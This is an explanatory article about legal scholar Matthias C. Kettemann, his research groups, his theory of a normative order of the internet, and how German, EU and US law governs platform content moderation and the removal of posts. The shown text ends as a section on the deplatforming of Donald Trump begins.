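# Matthias C. Kettemann on platform rules and the normative order of the internet

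## Kettemann's research groups and the law they study

Matthias C. Kettemann is a legal scholar who studies who makes the rules of online communication, what makes those rules legitimate, and how the private rules of companies such as Meta and Google relate to state law. He holds a chair at the University of Innsbruck in Austria and leads research at two German institutes, the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin and the Leibniz Institute for Media Research | Hans-Bredow-Institut (HBI) in Hamburg.

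He came to the subject from international law. According to HIIG's profile *Matthias C. Kettemann, Prof. Dr. LL.M. (Harvard)*, he studied in Graz, Geneva and at Harvard, and wrote his doctorate on the legal status of the individual in international law, a field that traditionally dealt with states. In 2014 he joined the research cluster "The Formation of Normative Orders" at Goethe University Frankfurt. Rainer Forst and Klaus Günther, who led the cluster, use "normative order" for the norms and values by which a society, or part of one, justifies the exercise of authority and the distribution of basic goods. Kettemann applied this idea to the internet in his habilitation, the second thesis that German-speaking universities have long expected of future professors. It became his book *The Normative Order of the Internet* (2020), in which he argues that online rules from very different sources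 belong to one such order. After interim posts in Heidelberg and Jena, he took up the Innsbruck chair for Innovation, Theory and Philosophy of Law on 1 September 2021. HBI (2021) announced at the time that he would keep his role in Hamburg.

### Two institutes and a chair

HIIG studies how digital technology affects society and deliberately combines disciplines. Three Berlin institutions (Humboldt University, the University of the Arts and the WZB Social Science Center) set it up together with HBI. By HIIG's own account, an unrestricted gift from Google paid for the institute's start, and Google's institutional funding lasted eleven years. Since 2025, three non-profit foundations have provided that funding.

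Until HIIG reorganised its research around the turn of 2026, Kettemann's group there was called "Global Constitutionalism and the Internet". Pohle, Schwarz and Höppner (2020), in *Researching Global Constitutionalism and the Internet at HIIG*, describe it as one of the institute's four founding departments and the most interdisciplinary of them. Its members asked what institutions could uphold principles familiar from national constitutions, such as human dignity, democracy and the separation of powers, where no single state is in charge. The theory in HIIG's *Global Constitutionalism and the Internet* starts from the individual rather than the structures of the state, a starting point close to that of Kettemann's doctorate.

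The successor is the broader research focus "New Technologies and the Future of Law", with Kettemann as head of research. HIIG's *New Technologies and the Future of Law* describes research on when, how and by whom rules should be made for artificial intelligence, quantum technologies, brain-computer interfaces and synthetic biology. The team still runs a European research network on the EU's platform law and takes part in Human in the Loop?, a project on the role of people in automated decisions. It now also draws on platform governance for lessons about other technologies, though rules made for social networks may not carry over to quantum computers.

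HBI is much older. The public broadcaster Nordwestdeutscher Rundfunk and Universität Hamburg founded it in 1950, and its home ground was radio and television. It joined the Leibniz Association, a group of publicly funded German research institutes, in 2019. Kettemann's programme there long had the title "Regulatory Structures and the Emergence of Rules in Online Spaces", and HBI's *RP 2 Regulatory Structures and the Emergence of Rules in Online Spaces* sets it three questions:

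- Which norms are at work in digital spaces, and what structures do they form together with algorithms and design?
- Through what processes do rules arise, and how does rule-making inside a platform affect rule-making outside it?
- Who takes part, with what power, and how do responsibility and legitimacy shift among them?

That title is now out of date, although it still appears in the running text of HBI's profile *Prof. Dr. Matthias C. Kettemann, LL.M. (Harvard)*, last updated in September 2026. HBI restructured itself at the beginning of 2026, and the programme became the area "Communication Structures and Their Governance". Kettemann heads it jointly with Tobias Mast, a lawyer who also co-led the old programme, and each leads one of its two research groups. Kettemann's group, "Opinion Formation", studies how people form their own views and what lawmakers, media and platforms must contribute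 to make that possible. Mast's group, "Order Formation", examines how rules emerge and how power and legitimacy are distributed among those involved, according to HBI's *Program Area 2 Communication Structures and Their Governance*. The theme closest to Kettemann's book now formally belongs to Mast's group, but the two have worked on the same material for years, including a large German commentary on EU platform law that they edited with others in 2024.

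At Innsbruck, Kettemann also heads the Institute for Theory and Future of Law and directs a laboratory for quantum ethics. His chair covers legal philosophy and method as well as internet law.

Kettemann is not the only person with roles at both German institutes. Wolfgang Schulz, a media lawyer at Universität Hamburg, has sat on HBI's board of directors since 2001 and now chairs it. He became a director of HIIG in February 2012, according to HBI's profile *Prof. Dr. Wolfgang Schulz*. He and Kettemann wrote a study of how Facebook makes its rules, published in 2020, and edited a 2023 volume on platform councils, which are bodies of citizens, experts or stakeholders that advise on or review a platform's rules and decisions. Katharina Mosene does research in Kettemann's team in Berlin and is vice-speaker of the institute council in Hamburg.

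The funders and partners of Kettemann's research groups have included companies with an interest in platform rules. A representative of Google's funding company sits on the board of the foundation that governs HIIG, according to HIIG's *Structure and organisation of the institute*, and HIIG's *Financing* names Facebook among its former partners, funders and supporters. The University of Innsbruck's profile page, *Univ.-Prof. Mag. Dr. Matthias C. Kettemann, LL.M. (Harvard)*, lists Google and Deutsche Telekom among his outside funders, alongside ministries, foundations and research councils. HIIG's stated safeguards are that its research directors set the agenda, private donations come without a fixed purpose, and an international advisory board reviews the work. HBI gets its basic funding from federal and state governments, but its trustees include people from the public broadcasters NDR and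 ZDF, which compete with platforms for audiences. None of this is evidence that a sponsor or trustee shaped a finding. These ties matter most where a study depended on a company's cooperation, as the one on Facebook did.

Kettemann also advises the people who make rules. He has appeared as an expert before the legal affairs, human rights and digital policy committees of the Bundestag, the German parliament. He has been rapporteur of expert groups on artificial intelligence and platform governance for the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation of 46 states, and for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. He is a member of UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science and technology, which in 2025 adopted reports on quantum technologies and space exploration. He consults for large listed German companies as well.

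### The law behind a deleted post

Suppose a woman in Leipzig writes an angry post about her city's mayor. By the next morning, the platform has removed it and told her that she broke its rule against harassment. What can she do?

If the city had removed the post, the answer would be fairly simple. Human rights bind states first, and so do the fundamental rights in Germany's constitution. A public authority that suppresses an opinion needs a basis in statute and a good enough reason, and she could take it to court. The platform is a company, and its obligations to her come primarily from a contract. When she opened her account, she accepted its terms of service. These normally incorporate the community standards, which are the platform's published rules on what users may post, and give the company a right to delete whatever breaks them. She had no say in the wording, and the company can rewrite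 it for everyone at once. Lawyers use the term "private ordering" for rules that private actors make for the people who use their services. Such rules can forbid a good deal that the law allows, such as nudity and perhaps a rude post about a mayor.

The doctrine of horizontal effect, under which fundamental rights also influence legal relations between private parties, can narrow the company's freedom. The classic German case, from 1958, concerned Erich Lüth, a Hamburg official who had called for a boycott of a new film by Veit Harlan, a director of antisemitic Nazi propaganda. The film companies sued, and a civil court ordered Lüth to stop. The Federal Constitutional Court overturned that order because the civil judges had given too little weight to his freedom of opinion. In a dispute between the woman in Leipzig and the platform, a civil court therefore has to interpret the open-ended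 parts of contract law, such as the duty of good faith, in light of her freedom of expression, and weigh that freedom against the company's own rights, including the freedom to run a business. She still cannot invoke her constitutional rights against the platform as directly as she could against the city. For years German courts disagreed about how much protection this gives users against a global platform.

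In the United States, the same argument would fail at the first step because the First Amendment restrains government and gives her no claim against a private company. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, also protects the company. Courts may not treat a platform as the publisher of what its users write, so the mayor could sue the woman for defamation but not the platform. The section also protects a platform that in good faith removes material it finds objectionable, even if the Constitution protects that material from the state. It does not cover federal criminal law, intellectual property claims or, since 2018, certain claims over sex trafficking. The company can therefore leave up or remove an ordinary post about a mayor with little legal risk.

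Germany chose a different course in 2017 with the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which applied to social networks with at least two million registered users in the country. They had to remove manifestly unlawful content within 24 hours of a complaint and other unlawful content, as a rule, within seven days. Companies that failed to run a proper complaints system risked fines of up to 50 million euros. The Act defined "unlawful" by a list of existing offences, including incitement to hatred and insult, and created no new speech crimes. But it gave companies an incentive to over-delete, because they could be fined for leaving too much up but not for deleting too much. HIIG's profile *Wolfgang Schulz, Prof. Dr* lists a 2017 article in which Schulz argued that the Act endangered the freedoms of communication. Two years later he, Kettemann and Amélie Heldt edited five HBI expert opinions on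 the Act's problems and potential.

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has since replaced the NetzDG. The EU adopted it in October 2022, and it has applied in full since 17 February 2024. As an EU regulation, it applies directly in every member state, but Jaursch (2023) points out in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf des deutschen Digitale-Dienste-Gesetzes* that the German parliament still had to name a supervisor and repeal the old law. The resulting statute, in force since May 2024, repealed nearly all of the NetzDG. Mast (2024) assessed the draft for the Bundestag in *Stellungnahme als Sachverständiger des Deutschen Bundestages zum Entwurf des Digitale-Dienste-Gesetzes (DDG)*.

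Unlike the NetzDG it replaced, the DSA has no 24-hour deadline, and it requires platforms to report fewer crimes to the police. According to the Bundestag's *Drucksache 20/10281*, the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's state governments, complained that the DSA requires a report only where someone's life or safety is at risk, whereas the NetzDG had a catalogue of offences that companies had to report.

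The DSA covers online intermediaries that offer services to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. It sets duties in tiers, and services in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Examples | Main duties added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intermediary services | Internet access providers | Clear terms of service, a contact point, public reports on moderation |
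| Hosting services | Web hosts, cloud storage | A way to report illegal content, reasons for each removal |
| Online platforms | Social networks, marketplaces | An internal complaints system, access to out-of-court dispute bodies |
| Very large platforms and search engines | Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Yearly assessment of risks to society, measures against them, independent audits, data for researchers |

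Small companies are exempt from many of these duties. The 45 million threshold is about a tenth of the EU's population. The German digital policy association D64 gives the usual justification for the top tier in its *Stellungnahme* (2026), arguing that services such as X and TikTok are central infrastructure for public communication and that their algorithms and moderation help determine which statements reach an audience.

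The European Commission alone supervises the extra duties of the very large services and can fine them up to six percent of worldwide annual turnover. For the rest, each member state has a Digital Services Coordinator, and the country where the company has its main EU office is normally responsible. Germany made its Federal Network Agency the coordinator, and Bitkom, the digital industry's association, welcomed that choice in its *Fragenkatalog* (2024).

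The platform must tell the woman in Leipzig why it deleted her post, review the decision if she complains, and engage with an independent dispute body if she turns to one, though that body's decision binds neither side. She can also still go to court. The title of Kettemann's talk on these bodies in Vienna in June 2026 included the phrase "The Privatization of Rights Protection". The phrase fits because private organisations now handle disputes over speech that would otherwise go to a judge or, more likely, not be heard at all.

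Kettemann and Schulz rejected opponents' charge that the DSA is censorship in a 2026 *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* article that HIIG lists under the English title "This is not censorship!". They have a point, because the DSA contains no list of forbidden opinions and leaves it to other laws to define what is illegal. The harder objection to answer is that the top tier's duty to reduce risks to elections and public debate also covers lawful speech, and a cautious company may meet that duty by deleting more of it.

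Soft law supplements these statutes with declarations, principles and recommendations that guide conduct but are not legally binding. Under the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), companies should respect human rights whatever the local law requires. In 2018 the Council of Europe adopted a recommendation on the responsibilities of internet intermediaries, prepared by an expert committee that Schulz chaired. The woman could not sue on the basis of either text, but Meta refers to the Guiding Principles in its human rights policy, so she could at least publicly call on the company to follow them.

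Her case still depends in large part on rules the company wrote itself. A parliament that bans something can point to an election and a constitution, and a court can strike the ban down, while the company can point to the box she ticked when she signed up. Kettemann and Schulz (2020) place their study, *Setting Rules for 2.7 Billion. A (First) Look into Facebook's Norm-Making System*, within a wider inquiry into what makes the rules for public debate legitimate when a company writes them. That question connects Kettemann's theory to his work on courts and platform councils.

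## The theory of a normative order of the internet

In *The Normative Order of the Internet* (2020), Kettemann asks how a platform's terms of service, a Russian data law, a UN declaration and an encryption standard relate to one another when no parliament or court has authority over all of them. He argues that they form a single legal order and that this order is legitimate. He condensed the argument in a working paper of the same title (2020), which contains his test for whether an individual norm is legitimate.

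### Froth, friction, fractures and fragmentation

Kettemann spends a long chapter on the evidence against a normative order before he argues for one. He starts with "normative froth", by which he means overlapping norms with no ranking among them. His main example is declarations of internet principles. About ten appeared in 2011 alone, from sources as different as the G8, UNESCO and a group of states that included China and Russia. In a 2013 comparison that Kettemann uses, Jeonghyun Baak and Carolina Rossini found 22 separate issues in 18 declarations. The same ideas recur under different names. Civil society groups, for example, write of human development where companies write of economic progress. Even a single declaration can be hard to use. Kettemann finds that the Council of Europe's ten principles of 2011 mix restated international law with policy wishes and descriptions of network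 architecture.

The count is weaker evidence than Kettemann wants it to be. Twenty-two issues are not many for 18 documents on so broad a subject, and he reports that the declarations overlap by as much as 80 percent on internet freedom. He also concedes that a principle gains strength when other bodies repeat it, so some of the froth may just be part of how a shared view forms.

Friction is a real conflict between norms or judgments. In *LICRA v. Yahoo!*, a French anti-racist league and a Jewish students' union sued Yahoo! in 2000 over Nazi memorabilia that people in France could see on its auction site. French criminal law forbids displaying such objects, and a Paris court ordered Yahoo! to keep French users out. Yahoo! then asked a US court to declare the order unenforceable under the First Amendment. A federal appeals court dismissed that case in 2006 without deciding the First Amendment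 question. Each side had a sound legal position under its own country's law, and no court had authority over both.

Fractures run deeper, because here the parties disagree about what kind of norm should govern at all. Kettemann discusses several, and three matter most for his argument:

- **State sovereignty.** At a 2012 conference of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, Russia, China and five other states proposed a sovereign right to regulate the "national internet segment". This clashed with the idea of one global network that states govern together with companies and civil society.
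- **Cyberwar.** A UN group of governmental experts agreed in 2015 that the UN Charter applies online. In 2017 the talks broke down over whether its rules on force and self-defence cover cyberattacks. Opponents argued that nobody could yet identify attackers reliably enough.
- **Surveillance.** Edward Snowden's disclosures of mass surveillance by the United States and its allies damaged trust in the network. Kettemann concludes that many states, Germany among them, broke international rules.

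If such conflicts multiply, the network can split. Kettemann lists 28 types of technical, commercial and governmental fragmentation. For example, two incompatible generations of internet addresses coexist. Facebook has offered people in poorer countries free access to a small selection of services instead of the open web. The Gaddafi regime could easily shut down the internet in Libya because all international traffic passed through one gateway.

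Kettemann does not think the internet will fragment completely. He relies on what the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, calls the internet's "invariants", such as global reach and open standards. A government or company that walls off its part of the network loses much of what made the network valuable, and this loss grows as fragmentation spreads. He wants law to reinforce this technical incentive to stay connected.

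### Which norms belong

Because almost everything people do now involves the internet in some way, Kettemann limits the normative order to matters with a material, non-trivial connection to the internet as a network of networks. The connection must also be normative, meaning that it bears on how people should use or develop the network. In his example, someone who looks up fridges online is using the internet only as a means to an end, so the search falls outside the order. The order does cover questions about how a smart fridge protects personal data, or whether hackers could add it to a network of hijacked devices. The boundary is imprecise, and a consumer law that covers both shops and websites could fall on either side of it.

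Norms inside the boundary come from public and private authors at the regional, national and international levels. They range in force from ius cogens, the few rules of international law that no treaty may set aside, to voluntary technical standards. Kettemann calls the third category of norms, alongside national and international law, the "normative tertium". It consists mainly of technical standards and soft law. This category is the book's most useful idea for understanding how the internet runs, because engineers' standards, not treaties, determine how a browser finds a website.

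In the working paper, Kettemann considers whether a body of mostly non-binding norms can be a legal order by comparing it with German law. German law contains industrial standards (DIN norms) that people follow because they trust the experts behind them, and nobody concludes from this that Germany lacks a legal order. Online, by contrast, binding norms are in the minority. The comparison is less helpful than it seems because a German judge can rely on a constitution and a hierarchy of laws to decide when a DIN norm applies. Kettemann's order lacks the features a sceptic would ask about, namely such a hierarchy and a central body to enforce the norms.

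### What Kettemann borrows

Kettemann draws on Forst and Günther, who describe a norm as a practical reason to act that comes with a claim to be binding. Statutes fit that description, and so do standards that engineers feel they ought to follow. Kettemann also adopts the idea, central to Forst's philosophy, that people subject to a norm have a right to a justification that holds generally and reciprocally. Roughly, nobody may claim a privilege that they would deny to others. An order therefore needs "narratives of justification", the accounts people give of why its rules deserve respect. Forst's standard concerns reasons that people could not fairly reject. The Hans-Bredow-Institut's podcast page about the book instead says that everyone in a society must accept the narrative, a requirement that, read literally, almost no law would meet.

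Thomas M. Franck, an American international lawyer, used legitimacy to explain why states mostly follow international law although no world police enforces it. He argued that a legitimate rule exerts a pull towards compliance because people believe that it came about through the right process. The pull is stronger when the rule is clear, when a recognised authority has given it symbolic approval, and when it fits well into a wider system of rules.

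Kettemann takes from Gunther Teubner, a Frankfurt legal sociologist, the idea that a sector of world society can have a constitution without having a state. He uses Teubner's term *Eigenverfassung*, roughly "own constitution", and argues that this is the right standard for the internet's order, which would fall short if measured against a state's constitution. In his view, though, a technical standard has the quality of law only if its making, content and application also pass objective checks based on human rights, so a sector is not left to judge itself. Kettemann calls the point at which private arrangements would displace democratic law the "legal singularity", and he presents his order as a defence against it.

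The ideas Kettemann borrows from Franck and Forst are hard to combine, because Franck describes what people believe about a rule, while Forst is concerned with whether it could be justified to them. Billions of people comply with terms of service they have never read because their friends are on the platform, but this strong pull toward compliance is almost no evidence that the terms could be justified to them.

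### The legitimacy test

Kettemann applies his test to norms specific to the order, such as principles of internet governance. Treaties and statutes already have established sources of legitimacy, so he would question theirs only if they substantially violated a core principle of the order, for instance if they were adopted without a minimum of consultation. The legal status of Germany's NetzDG, for example, was not in doubt, though it may have been a flawed law.

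Formally, such a norm must emerge from a multi-stakeholder process, one that involves governments, companies, civil society and the technical community. This process takes the place of Franck's recognised authority. Materially, the norm must meet four conditions:

- It is determinate enough for its purpose, which leaves room for non-binding texts.
- It coheres with the core principles of the order, among them human rights, an unfragmented network, security and stability.
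- It is consonant with the order's values as its principles express them.
- It fits systematically into the order as a whole.

Coherence with principles and consonance with values are hard to tell apart because Kettemann derives the values from the principles. He adds that norms from such processes are often good solutions in their own right, which gives them legitimacy through their results.

Transport Layer Security 1.3 (TLS 1.3), a protocol that encrypts traffic between browsers and websites, shows how the test works. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open association of engineers that writes many of the internet's core standards, published it in 2018. The IETF decides by "rough consensus", which Kettemann explains as the dominant view prevailing without everyone having to agree. Anyone may join a working group's mailing list and object. People from the financial industry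 did so during the work on TLS 1.3, because the new version dropped an older way of exchanging keys that let a bank use its own server's private key to decrypt recorded traffic on its network and search it for fraud or faults. The working group refused to keep the older method because a thief who had the key could also read old conversations.

The process partly meets the formal condition. It was open and the banks got a hearing, but people take part in the IETF as individuals, and few governments or ordinary users follow its work. Kettemann points out that lack of specialist knowledge is a very effective barrier to entry, and that the IETF's legitimacy does not come from elections.

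The material conditions are easier to meet. The specification is precise enough for programs by different makers to connect. It keeps the network interoperable and protects privacy, which meets the conditions on principles and values. It also fits the surrounding law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to secure personal data taking into account the state of the art, and a current encryption standard helps give that phrase meaning. For Kettemann, such links matter in themselves, because national legal systems legitimise tertium norms when they refer to them, transpose them or apply them.

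TLS 1.3 meets the conditions mainly because it is a good standard. But the banks had a point, since fraud detection also serves security. The conditions include no rule for weighing one kind of security against another, and in practice the engineers decided. The case is harder when an unelected body's standard protects privacy better than a law passed by a parliament. Kettemann recognises this as a paradox of legitimacy. His general rule is that international legal commitments and their national counterparts take precedence over technical necessity. This rule settles the case only if someone has the authority to decide that the weaker law violates the right to privacy.

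### Does the argument hold?

Kettemann calls the order itself legitimate because it is "a necessary order to ensure protection of and from the internet". The internet is critical infrastructure that no state can secure alone, so people need some order. But it does not follow that they owe anything to the present one, in which a few companies and engineering bodies hold much of the power.

Kettemann gives the example of Vienna, where the authorities numbered the city's houses between 1770 and 1772. They announced this as a measure against crime, but they actually wanted more tax revenue and a better way to find recruits for the army. He concludes that ordering is not good in itself and should be judged by its real purpose. On a charitable reading, his argument rests only partly on necessity, since he also relies on the legitimacy of the treaties and statutes within the order and on the participants'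 right to a justification. That right is worth more where participants have somewhere to claim it, which for now usually means a national court.

The formal half of the test depends on the term "multi-stakeholder", which Kettemann distrusts. He observes that governments seeking state control of the internet also use it, and that it has become so malleable that it no longer denotes real inclusion of all relevant actors. The ambiguity goes back to the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN summit held in 2003 and 2005, where states promised everyone full involvement but reserved authority over public policy for themselves. The term can describe both a consultation after which ministers decide alone and a process in which companies and activists help write the text. Kettemann could fix this by specifying, for example, who must see drafts and who must answer objections. Without such detail,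 an organiser can meet the formal condition simply by inviting a wide range of participants.

Kettemann also makes a testable prediction that attempts to establish norms will fail if those norms conflict with the order's key principles or do not cohere with its other norms. Some cases fit this prediction, such as the proposal for "national internet segments", which failed at the 2012 conference.

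Data localisation does not fit the theory. Since September 2015, Russia has required companies to store data about Russian citizens on servers in Russia. Kettemann treats such rules as a cause of fragmentation, so his theory gives reason to expect this one to fail. But Russia blocked the professional network LinkedIn in 2016 for non-compliance and tightened the law in 2025. Kettemann also lists related rules in Vietnam, South Korea and Australia.

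One could defend the prediction by saying that a law "fails" if it never gains general acceptance, even where the state enforces it. One could also argue that some localisation is not dissonant, since Kettemann grants that local storage can protect citizens' data better and that public authorities need it. Either defence removes much of the prediction's content, because one can then reclassify any law that survives as failed or as not dissonant.

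Norms that fit the order can also fail. In 2014 governments, companies, engineers and civil society groups drew up the NETmundial principles in São Paulo. Few texts match Kettemann's order more closely, yet he reports that the attempt to make them a key commitment for internet governance did not succeed. If dissonant norms can also last, fit with the order is not a good predictor of which norms survive. Backing from a state with police and courts is probably a better one. Kettemann's point about the invariants holds up better, since it requires only that a state lose a lot by isolating its network. He notes that even China has to leave its network some global reach.

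How much order there is also depends on what one counts. Theodore Christakis and Karine Bannelier, two international lawyers, wrote in 2018 of a "huge void in international regulation" after the UN expert talks on cybersecurity had failed. Kettemann replies that there is no void, because the normative order of the internet is flexible enough to cover cybersecurity too. Both sides can be right. Kettemann can cite many norms, including the ban on intervention in other states' affairs and a duty of due diligence. But a government whose hospitals have just gone offline needs to know whether it may respond in self-defence, and Kettemann himself sees a fracture in the order on that point. Another UN expert group reached consensus in 2021, again without settling when a cyberattack justifies self-defence.

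Scholars of "digital constitutionalism" offer a rival approach by applying constitutional values to private power online. Nicolas Suzor, an Australian legal scholar, proposed in 2018 to judge platforms by the rule of law, asking whether their rules are consensual, transparent, stable and fairly enforced. He examined the terms of service of 14 large platforms and found that they did poorly. His question is narrower than Kettemann's, and it lets him judge specific platforms as rulers. Kettemann also covers treaties and technical standards, and he can explain how a norm from one system gains force in another, but his theory sets a test that is much harder to fail.

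Two evaluators, one of them Kettemann's own adviser, assessed the habilitation on which the book is based, and the Social Science Open Access Repository lists the published version as peer reviewed. The bookseller Schweitzer Online reprints endorsements, including one from Urs Gasser of Harvard, who called the book a significant contribution, but such praise is weak evidence about a theory.

In 2025 Kettemann returned to the coexistence of rule systems in an Oxford Handbook chapter on normative pluralism, written with Anna Sophia Tiedeke. Pluralists hold that several systems of norms can govern the same people at once, with no final authority over those systems. The more independent the systems are, the less sense it makes to speak of one order of the internet. This tension was present from the beginning of Kettemann's project, which the Frankfurt cluster Normative Orders announced as a model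 of a "legitimate supranational order" while also describing that order as competing and overlapping with others. Facebook, whose rules may amount to an order of their own, let him study one such system from the inside.

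## Platform rules, state law and the removal of politicians

Facebook's community standards are an example of private ordering. Mast, Kettemann and Schulz write in *Private ordering of media organisations and platform operators*, a 2024 handbook chapter, that in a liberal legal system private actors cannot bind strangers without their consent, and the state cannot give them the power to do so. A platform's rules therefore apply to users because of a contract.

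Mast and colleagues hold that users' consent can legitimise the rules only if it is voluntary and informed, which hardly ever happens with terms as long as a platform's. Voting has not worked well either. When Facebook let its users vote on its terms in 2009, 668,872 people took part, less than one percent of those registered. Unlike a newspaper's code of ethics, which binds only the people who work there, a platform's rules bind millions of users, and the company can delete a post without going to court first.

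### How Facebook made its rules

Kettemann and Schulz wanted to know how such rules come about inside a company. Kettemann did the fieldwork. He sat in on meetings of Facebook's Product Policy team for a week in late August 2019, joined further meetings and interviews online in October and November, and held final interviews in early December. He made 751 numbered notes and followed 15 policy processes that ran in parallel. A rule change normally took this path:

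1. The team collected signals that a rule needed attention, for instance from moderators, research or public debate.
2. A coordinator took on the topic and introduced it at the Product Policy Forum, a meeting of about 30 employees at headquarters and some 75 in other offices.
3. A working group planned talks with outside groups and academics, while in-house researchers reviewed the literature. Senior management gave feedback.
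4. After a trial presentation, the proposal went back to the Forum, which weighed the alternatives and adopted a change or declined to.
5. Staff settled the wording, trained the moderators and published the new rule.

A former employee remembered Facebook's guideline in 2008 as deleting whatever "makes you feel bad in your gut". The rules had developed considerably since then, but staff built them largely without reference to state law or international human rights. In the working groups, people raised concerns about enforcement, consistency and conditions in particular countries, but rarely tied them to a legal norm or even to the company's published values. American ideas of free speech and civil rights had some influence. "We are making rules up", one employee told Kettemann. He never heard anyone use a commercial argument for or against a change, though he and Schulz accept that staff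 may have internalised commercial interests or discussed them elsewhere.

A rule can respect freedom of expression without citing a treaty, and "voice", Facebook's leading value, overlaps with it considerably. The missing references matter more for outsiders, because if the people who write a rule do not measure it against human rights, a user who objects has no agreed standard to hold them to.

The study has serious limits, most of which Kettemann and Schulz disclose. It covers one company over a few months, and the staff knew a researcher was watching. Facebook checked the paper for confidential information before publication, although it asked for no removals and paid for none of the work. Its agreement with the researchers also prevents anyone who wants to replicate the analysis from seeing the notes. The biggest gap is that Kettemann could not establish when Mark Zuckerberg, the chief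 executive, or his deputy Sheryl Sandberg stepped in.

The process perhaps half meets Kettemann's own test of legitimacy. Outside groups had a real chance to comment, but Facebook chose them, usually kept their names confidential and made the decision itself. It tended to consult people again if they had been helpful before. Kettemann and Schulz worry that this selection favours individual liberties over social rights. Facebook was also testing a way to prioritise proposals that would let it handle contentious changes of low importance through internal guidance and training materials.

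Meta's rule changes of 7 January 2025 do not appear to have followed the process that Kettemann observed. The company announced an end to third-party fact-checking in the United States and loosened its rules on hate speech, for example by allowing users to call gay and transgender people mentally ill. In April 2025 the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and departing from its regular procedure. The *New York Times* had reported that a small circle around Zuckerberg prepared the changes in about six weeks. Consultation had always been voluntary, so management could skip it even for major changes.

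### Can a court overrule the platform?

Users can bring must-carry claims, which are legal demands that a platform restore or keep up a post or account. Kettemann and Tiedeke (2020) compared how such claims fared in the United States and Germany in *Back up*.

In the United States, no must-carry claim against a platform had succeeded by then. Courts mostly relied on Section 230 and refused to treat platforms as state actors. PragerU, a conservative video producer, argued that YouTube performed a public function, but a federal court in California held that hosting videos is neither traditionally nor exclusively a government task. The most helpful precedent for users was *PruneYard* (1980), in which the Supreme Court let people hand out leaflets in a shopping centre against the owner's wishes. But their right came from California's constitution, and courts have not extended it to social networks.

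The Supreme Court strengthened the platforms' position in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Texas had forbidden large platforms to moderate by viewpoint, and Florida had forbidden them to ban candidates for office. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority wrote that a company makes protected expressive choices when it selects and arranges posts in a feed like Facebook's. It did not decide whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. A law that forces platforms to host politicians would therefore face a constitutional obstacle even if Congress repealed Section 230.

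German users have had more success in court. From 2018, several courts called Facebook a "public marketplace" and held that it could not delete lawful opinions. Others objected that this would bind a company as tightly as the state. Kettemann and Tiedeke find the objection convincing, because courts applying fundamental rights between private parties ("horizontal effect") must balance the rights of both sides. They still argue that platforms with a key role in public debate must treat users equally. Their best evidence is a Federal Constitutional Court order of May 2019. Days before the European elections, the Court ordered Facebook to temporarily unblock the page of Der III. Weg, a small far-right party.

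In this interim order, the Court compared the harm to the party if it had to wait with the harm to Facebook if it had to comply, and did not decide whether the party had a lasting right to its page. Kettemann and Tiedeke still thought it very likely that the Court would extend its reasoning from equal treatment to freedom of expression. According to the chapter by Mast and colleagues, the Constitutional Court had not yet given a final answer.

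On 29 July 2021, Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, held that Facebook may forbid speech that the law permits, since the company has fundamental rights of its own. But Facebook may not exclude people arbitrarily. It has to tell users about a deletion, give them a hearing before it suspends their account, and then decide again. Because Facebook's terms promised none of this, the court struck down the relevant clauses and ordered the company to restore the posts. The users won on procedural grounds, so Facebook could keep its ban on hate speech and revise its terms.

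The DSA takes a similar approach for the whole EU. Article 14(4) requires a company to enforce its terms of service diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard to users' fundamental rights. Articles 17, 20 and 21 require platforms to give reasons, hear complaints and engage with a certified dispute body. The reasons must include the facts, the legal provision or contract clause, and any use of automation. Platforms must also give reasons when they make a post harder to find or suspend an account. Users have at least six months after the decision to complain to the platform, free of charge.

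Mast and colleagues compare the reporting procedure for unlawful content, the complaint system and the dispute body to the first, second and third levels of a court system. Users can also complain to the national regulator.

Article 14 comes closest to a must-carry rule, but it sets no test for when a platform must restore a post, and lawyers disagree about whether it limits only how platforms enforce their rules or also what the rules contain. Article 17 is easier to apply. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X had broken the DSA by failing to give proper reasons to Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher whose account it had made harder to find after he shared an article about an EU bill. As in the German case, the user won because of how the platform had treated him, and the court did not have to rewrite the platform's rules on speech.

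### How moderators apply German law

Statements of reasons help only if the reasons are right. In *Mapping interpretations of the law in online content moderation in Germany*, Wagner, Kettemann and colleagues (2024) tested this with data from a medium-sized German platform, provided on condition of anonymity. From almost 2.9 million posts made between January and April 2019, they drew one random sample of 800 posts and another of 800 deleted posts. Two advanced law students classified each post under German law and typical platform rules, without knowing that one sample consisted of deleted posts. Three senior colleagues helped them settle disagreements.

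In the second sample, the platform had deleted 29 posts as illegal. The researchers agreed in three cases, all concerning illegal drugs, and considered the other 26 posts lawful, including advice on which shoes or computer to buy. They also considered 28 posts illegal that the moderators had deleted on other grounds. In the general sample, the researchers found seven illegal posts, five of which were still online.

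The researchers could justify only about a fifth of the 800 deletions under either the law or platform rules. One deleted comment argued that Germany would only harm itself by leaving the EU. The one-fifth figure is less certain, however, because the list of platform rules came from Facebook and one smaller German platform, and some deletions may have followed a house rule missing from that list.

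The legal judgments are also less reliable than they seem. Wagner and colleagues report that the two students agreed on about 95 percent of posts, but most posts are obviously lawful, which makes agreement easy. The students initially disagreed on 60 of the deleted posts (7.5 percent), about twice as many as the team finally judged illegal. When both considered a post in the general sample illegal, they mostly gave different reasons. Still, some posts, such as shoe advice, are almost certainly lawful under German law.

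The students took up to 53 minutes on some decisions, while moderators at one Facebook contractor had about 30 seconds per post. The study recommends legal training and more time for moderators, and better access for researchers. Its data come from a single platform and predate the DSA, so they cannot show whether the new duties have helped. The findings still give users a good reason to contest a notice that their post is illegal.

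### The removal of Donald Trump

On 6 January 2021, supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol while Congress was confirming his election defeat. Within days, the largest social networks had suspended the sitting president's accounts, and payment companies such as Stripe had stopped processing payments for his campaign. Removing a person or group from an online service is called deplatforming.

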